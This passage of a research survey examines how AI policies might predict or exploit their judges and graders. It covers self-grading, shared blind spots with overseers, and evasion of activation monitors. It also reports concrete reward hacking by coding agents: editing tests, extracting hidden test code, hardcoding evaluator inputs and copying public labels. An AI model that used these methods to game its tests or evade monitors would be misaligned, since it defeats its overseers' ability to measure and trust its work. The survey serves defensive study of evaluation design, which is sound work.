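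*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) argues that results like Binder and colleagues' could come from differences between the models. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it might predict itself best without any special access to its own workings. Comparing it with an almost identical model would show whether it has such access.

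They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where a model's actual preferences can be read directly from its probabilities. If a model gives one sentence a log probability of −20 and another −26, it prefers the first by 6. They also asked the model which sentence was better. For every pair of models $A$ and $B$, they then computed the correlation

$$\mathrm{corr}\left(\text{stated preferences of } A,\ \text{actual preferences of } B\right).$$

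If $A$ could access its own probabilities, this correlation should be noticeably higher when $B$ is $A$ itself than when $B$ is a closely related model.

They found no such jump. On the grammar questions, a model's statements predicted its own preferences no better than they predicted those of a version trained from a different random seed. The match was significantly worse only for unrelated models. A model's statements and its own preferences also agreed only loosely, even though both usually favored the grammatical sentence.

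The studies are hard to reconcile because their methods differ. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song, Mahowald and Hu tested models without that training. But Binder and colleagues also compared models as different as Llama and GPT-4o. Repeating their experiment with two models that differ only in random seed would help settle whether the advantage comes from self-access or from similarity.

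A policy could predict its overseer just by being similar to it, without knowing anything about itself that a close relative couldn't also work out. If models predict their relatives about as well as they predict themselves, a policy would predict a judge from the same model family nearly as well as it predicts itself. This is an inference from the grammar results, which involved no judges or rewards.

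Against a frozen judge, true self-access might even be less useful to a policy than similarity to the judge. Binder and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model to predict its own behavior, then changed that behavior with further training. The model predicted its new behavior with 35.4% accuracy and its old behavior with only 21.7%. A policy whose self-predictions keep up with its own changes in this way would gradually get worse at predicting a judge that stayed as it was at the start. This suggests that the policy would predict a live judge, which changes along with it, better than a frozen one, but no experiment has tested this with a real judge.

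### Access to internal states

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition of introspection, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation. The paper compares weaker definitions to crediting someone with sensing their own fever after they read a thermometer.

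One experiment used temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then classified their own temperature as high or low. The answer was nearly always "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models were no more accurate about their own sentences than about another model's, and no better than chance. They seem to have inferred the temperature from the style of the text, as any reader could.

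By this definition, a policy that predicts its judge's verdicts because both came from the same base model may have no privileged access. If the base model is public, an outsider could ask it to grade the same answer using similar compute. The prediction could still help the policy get a high score, so the definition is better for deciding when to trust a model's reports about itself than for measuring how well the model could exploit a judge.

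*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) provides stronger evidence of internal access. Lindsey recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. They sometimes reported the injected thought before it had affected any of their words, so in those cases they couldn't have inferred it from their own output.

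Lindsey also found that models have some control over their activations. When told to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, a model represented the concept more strongly than when told not to think about them. He describes these abilities as "highly unreliable", and the experiments involved only a few activations in an artificial set-up. The abilities may have improved since the Opus models of 2025, but noticing a concept is a much weaker ability than reading the weights or computing how a score would change with each word.

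The ability to predict an overseer's judgments would matter most when the overseer is a monitor that reads activations. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) found that models can partly infer from a monitor's past verdicts what it detects, although prompting alone did not lead to evasion.

### Self-grading as a source of queries

A policy that can reason before it answers could write a draft, ask itself how it would grade the draft, and revise. Each time it asks, it uses its own judgment as a surrogate for the overseer's. These self-queries take only some computation and leave no record with the overseer, so a developer who limits or logs how often the policy can consult its monitor would not see them unless someone reads the reasoning.

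These queries don't provide gradients, even if the surrogate has the same weights as the overseer. The policy has to propose a change and judge the new draft to find a better one.

A simple model gives a rough idea of what the queries are worth. Suppose a policy writes $n$ drafts, grades them itself and submits the best. If its grades and the overseer's scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the submitted draft will on average beat a typical one on the overseer's scale by

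$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_n,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the overseer's scores and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. With direct access to the overseer's scores, the gain would be $\sigma m_n$. The table shows how many drafts the overseer itself would have to score for the same gain:

| Drafts the policy grades itself | Equivalent overseer queries, ρ = 0.5 | Equivalent overseer queries, ρ = 0.9 |
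|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 11 |
| 100 | 6 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 340 |

So a loosely related surrogate quickly stops being useful, while a close one can replace hundreds of real queries. Surrogates matter mainly for monitors that the policy can't query during training.

A policy can raise its score without exploiting its overseer. Suppose the overseer's score is an answer's quality plus an error, and the policy's own grade is the same quality plus its own error. If the two errors are unrelated, choosing the draft with the best self-grade improves quality without favoring the overseer's mistakes. If they are identical, it favors those mistakes exactly as much as querying the overseer directly would. So how far a policy exploits its overseer this way depends on how correlated their errors are, as it does for judges that share a base model. The table's arithmetic and this conclusion come from a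 simplified model, not measurements of real policies.

### What a shared blind spot hides from the policy

When a policy and its overseer make the same errors, the policy exploits them without recognizing them. If both have learned the same wrong date for a treaty, say 1846 instead of 1848, the policy will judge 1846 to be correct. To exploit the mistake knowingly, it would have to recognize that the answer is wrong and predict that the overseer will accept it. It can't recognize the error if the two share the blind spot completely and judge from the same information in the same context.

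This limits self-grading more than it first appears to. Suppose the overseer passes 30 of 100 bad answers. The policy recognizes six of those 30 as bad, along with 63 of the 70 that the overseer catches. If it were willing to submit an answer it knew to be bad, it would have 69 to choose from, and only six of them (about 9%) would pass. Asking "how would I grade this?" wouldn't pick out those six, because the policy would fail all 69. Finer grades might help somewhat, since the overseer is probably more likely to pass an answer that the policy only narrowly rejects. But to find the six reliably, the policy needs to know how the overseer's judgment differs from its own.

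Extra information can provide that knowledge. Suppose the policy finds the treaty in a file and learns the correct date, while the overseer sees only the final answer. The policy now knows 1846 is wrong, and it may also be able to infer that the overseer will accept 1846, because it would have done so itself before reading the file. The shared origin helps the policy only when combined with information the overseer lacks. A policy that invents a quotation is in a similar position if it has a record of finding no source and the overseer doesn't have that record.

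Two copies of a model with identical weights can judge the same work differently if their contexts differ. A policy that can reason for thousands of tokens may notice an error that a copy misses when asked for an immediate score. In Anthropic's experiment, invented documents gave the model general facts about its graders, which it could use without finding the graded answers any better itself. A judge trained on the same documents might know about the biases and still apply them. Models also go easier on work that appears as their own in the same conversation, so a policy's grade for its draft may differ from the one a copy would give in a new conversation, which makes its self-grades a less accurate guide to the overseer's judgment.

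No published experiment has tested this argument as a whole. To measure how much a shared origin helps, a direct test could give a policy and an unrelated model the same record of a judge's verdicts and compare how well they predict new ones, first for a judge from the policy's family and then for a judge from a different family. To measure the effect of extra information, it could give the policy a file that the judge can't see and check whether the judge accepts the policy's wrong answers more often.

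FAR.AI's essay adds in a footnote that recognizing an exploit may be easier than producing one. If so, an overseer with the same capability and information as the policy could catch many exploits that the policy had to work hard to find. But a policy that comes across an exploit by chance during sampling might also recognize it and use it again deliberately. The asymmetry doesn't help either model with a fully shared blind spot, because neither recognizes the problem.

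Developers can make it harder for a policy to knowingly exploit its overseer by showing the overseer the files and tool results that the policy saw, and by giving it as much room to reason as the policy had. This removes some of the policy's advantage, but the two models remain just as similar, so the overseer would still miss mistakes that both make.

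## Agents that can read their grader's code

A coding agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files in a workspace. When it finishes, and sometimes along the way, a program scores the result, for instance by testing the agent's code or comparing its predictions with the correct answers. Sometimes the agent can open the file that contains this program's code, which gives the trained model itself white-box access to its grader.

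Some benchmarks deliberately let agents read their grader's code. In *EvilGenie* (2025), which measures how often agents exploit their graders, each agent works in a folder with a programming problem, a template for the solution, a file of test cases and the script that runs them. The agent can read, edit and run all four files. The benchmark holds back up to ten test cases per problem without telling the agent, so a solution written only for the visible cases is likely to fail some of the hidden ones.

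### Reading code and reading weights

Suppose an agent answers a 100-question quiz, and the grading program computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{answers submitted}}.$$

Anyone who reads this line can see that the program divides by the number of questions answered when it should divide by 100. An agent can therefore get a perfect score by answering only the one question it is sure of. To discover this, an agent that sees only its scores would have to leave questions out and notice that its score went up. If it always answers all 100, it can't detect the flaw from its scores.

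A reward model can have an equally simple flaw, such as scoring answers higher when they contain lists, but an agent would learn almost nothing about it by reading a file of 7 billion weights. To find the flaw, the agent would have to score trial answers or search with gradients, as Kwa and colleagues did with Starling. Grading code usually provides no gradient, because a test either passes or fails, but an agent that understands the code can find flaws without one.

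An agent that understands a flaw can't always exploit it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted several kinds of weakness in test environments and compared how often models won with and without exploiting them. Reading a planted solution file reliably raised the win rate, but exploiting bugs in an environment's logic helped only in some cases. Reading the grader's code is also less informative when the code just passes the work to a language model with a list of criteria, because the agent learns the criteria but not the model's blind spots.

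### METR's 2025 findings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited its graders far more often on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems, than on HCAST, a larger and more varied set of software tasks. METR found exploitation in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (about 30%) and 8 of 1,087 HCAST runs (0.7%). It suggested that the rates differed because o3 could see the entire scoring function in the RE-Bench tasks.

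The comparison fits that explanation but can't establish it, because the two sets differ in other ways. In RE-Bench tasks, the agent often has to push a number as high or low as it can, which may itself encourage shortcuts. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that METR's rates are specific to the tasks and to the software around the model. It recommends reporting, along with such rates, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code and whether the behavior continues once the loophole is closed.

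METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. The exploitation rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. In a small independent replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, o3 exploited the grader in all 10 runs of one RE-Bench task. Clearer instructions didn't help, but an instruction that described more of the situation cut the number to 3 in 10.

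Instructions had much larger effects in some later experiments. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), telling GPT-5 to stop and report any faulty test reduced its exploitation of the tests from 92% to 1% on one set of programming problems. GPT-5 could read the tests equally well under both prompts, so access alone doesn't determine whether a model will use what it reads.

Studies also disagree about whether reading the grader is itself misconduct. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) doesn't count reading the test files as misconduct if the agent doesn't edit them. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, counts obtaining hidden test content as misconduct even if the agent never uses it, though it doesn't treat tests that were in the workspace from the start as hidden. When an agent has permission to read its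 tests, a high rate of reading is therefore weak evidence of exploitation. Only the agent's later actions can show whether it used the tests to understand the task or to get around it.

### When the answers are in the workspace

An agent may also find the correct answers, which are more directly useful than the scoring rule. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build predictive models. The workspace contained a public set of examples with their correct labels, and a simulated user repeatedly reported the score on that set and asked the agent to improve it. The researchers kept a second, private set out of the agent's reach.

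The first experiment used a single program file and ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 five times each. In all ten runs, the agent used the public labels as a shortcut and reached a perfect public score, while accuracy on the private examples averaged about 81%. The larger experiment covered 34 tasks and 13 models, and 403 of its 1,326 runs contained exploitation. GPT models mostly copied the labels into their predictions, while Claude models more often trained on them, which is less blatant.

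Models that did better on the private examples also tended to exploit more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. But Rogero finds the evidence on capability mixed. *SpecBench* (2026), for example, measured exploitation as the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible and held-out tests, and found less of it in more capable models.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just contain an ordinary bug, so a gap of this kind doesn't necessarily show cheating. Chen and colleagues avoided relying on the gap by having a language model inspect each round's code for use of the labels.

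### GPT-5.6 Sol and the time-horizon estimate

Exploitation can make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
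|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated can underestimate its ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

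METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An agent may therefore be able to read a grader that its designers believe is hidden.

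METR is somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since it takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. METR would worry more if later models showed much less of this behavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### What hiding the grader achieves

Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of hiding tests more directly than METR did, by varying agents' access to the tests while keeping the tasks the same. They altered tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2 while the test requires 3. Any solution that passes must violate the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents exploit the tests.

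With full access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. Both sets came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in real software projects. The researchers then compared three kinds of access:

| Access to the tests | Exploitation | Legitimate performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Common | High |
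| Read only | Lower for models that mainly edit tests | About as high as with full access |
| None | Near zero | Lower |

Like an algorithm that trains through its judge, an agent that can edit its tests has more than white-box access. Making the tests read-only removes this extra power, and it worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by changing tests. But it doesn't stop a model from writing code that recognizes a particular test and returns the value needed to pass.

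The near-zero figure for hidden tests partly results from the experiment's design. An agent that can't see a test that requires 3 has no reason to return 3 when the instructions imply 2. The few solutions that still passed seemed mostly to be written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests. The experiment shows that hiding the tests removes the opportunity to exploit these particular errors, but not whether the model would exploit a flaw it could discover without reading the tests.

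The loss in legitimate performance has a simple likely cause. Tests also explain the task, particularly when the written instructions are vague. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, separate the two kinds of information in a grader's code: the scoring rule, which can help an agent write a better program, and the fixed test cases, which it can fit without improving the program in general. They studied agents that repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. On a task about filtering noise from signals, they ran three systems with the scoring code readable and with it hidden, then tested the finished programs on new cases. One system, EvoTrias, was their own. The table shows how much readable code changed the score:

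| System | Original test cases | New cases of the same kinds | New kinds of signal and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | +0.129 | +0.104 | +0.066 |
| CORAL, four agents | +0.081 | +0.040 | −0.020 |
| EvoTrias | +0.070 | +0.013 | −0.020 |
| Average | +0.093 | +0.052 | +0.009 |

On average, about nine tenths of the apparent gain disappeared on the new kinds of signal. But the single CORAL agent kept half of its gain, so reading the code evidently taught it something useful about the task. Each set-up had only three runs, so losses of 0.020 could be chance. On a geometry task with one fixed problem and no separate test cases to fit, making the grader's code readable changed the score by less than 1%.

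These results suggest telling agents the scoring rule but hiding the test cases. EvoTrias does roughly this, giving the agent the objective, the constraints and the meaning of the score while keeping the evaluator private. Keeping the grading criteria out of the workspace until the agent finishes can also help. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, copies them in only after the agent's turn ends, and it also stops any processes the agent left running.

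Developers can sometimes reduce exploitation without hiding the tests. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's exploitation rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with little loss on the original tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

### What an agent can do without the code

An agent with a hidden grader has to rely on guesses and any scores it receives, but it can often build its own surrogate for the grader. In the research tasks described in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), an agent can hold out some of its training data and use a validation score to guide its work, while the true test score stays hidden. Optimizing such a surrogate usually improves the real work too, because the agent built it from the task's data without knowing the grader's mistakes.

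Guessing how the grader works is less reliable than reading its code. *BenchShield* (2026) found exploitation in 314 of 456 agent runs, but some of the attempts relied on features of the workspace that the grader ignored. Reviewers could tell this only because records of the grader's output had survived. Hiding the code can therefore make attempts fail without making agents try less often, and a developer who looks only at scores would miss the failed attempts.

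Hiding the code also doesn't fix flaws in the scoring rule. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a signal-filtering task whose score rewards smoothness so strongly that an overly smooth signal can score higher than the exact correct one, which gets 0.727. An agent can find this flaw without seeing the formula by trying smoother and smoother outputs, as a policy learning from scores alone would. Hiding the code may even delay a fix, since fewer people can read the rule and notice the mistake.

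The agent's own submissions can reveal what the designers meant to hide. *AgentDiscover* kept the evaluator and its private files outside the workspace, but the submitted programs still had to run on the evaluator's inputs. Some programs printed those inputs, and later ones contained ready-made answers for them. In the strongest run, this raised the score to 0.201, from a best honest score of 0.153. Designers have to restrict what the evaluator sends back as well as which files the agent can open.

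Sometimes a model can find the answers outside the grader's code. Rogero cites a review in which Cursor, a coding software company, examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a public benchmark. An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known fix. A model may also have learned about a public grader from documents in its training data, in which case hiding the grader's file would not remove that knowledge.

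Agents can try to find out how a hidden grader works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents in the July Hugging Face incident seemed to be trying mainly to understand their scorer, rather than to steal answer keys. One incident can't show how common this is, but it gives developers a reason to fix known flaws in a scoring rule even when they believe no agent can read it.
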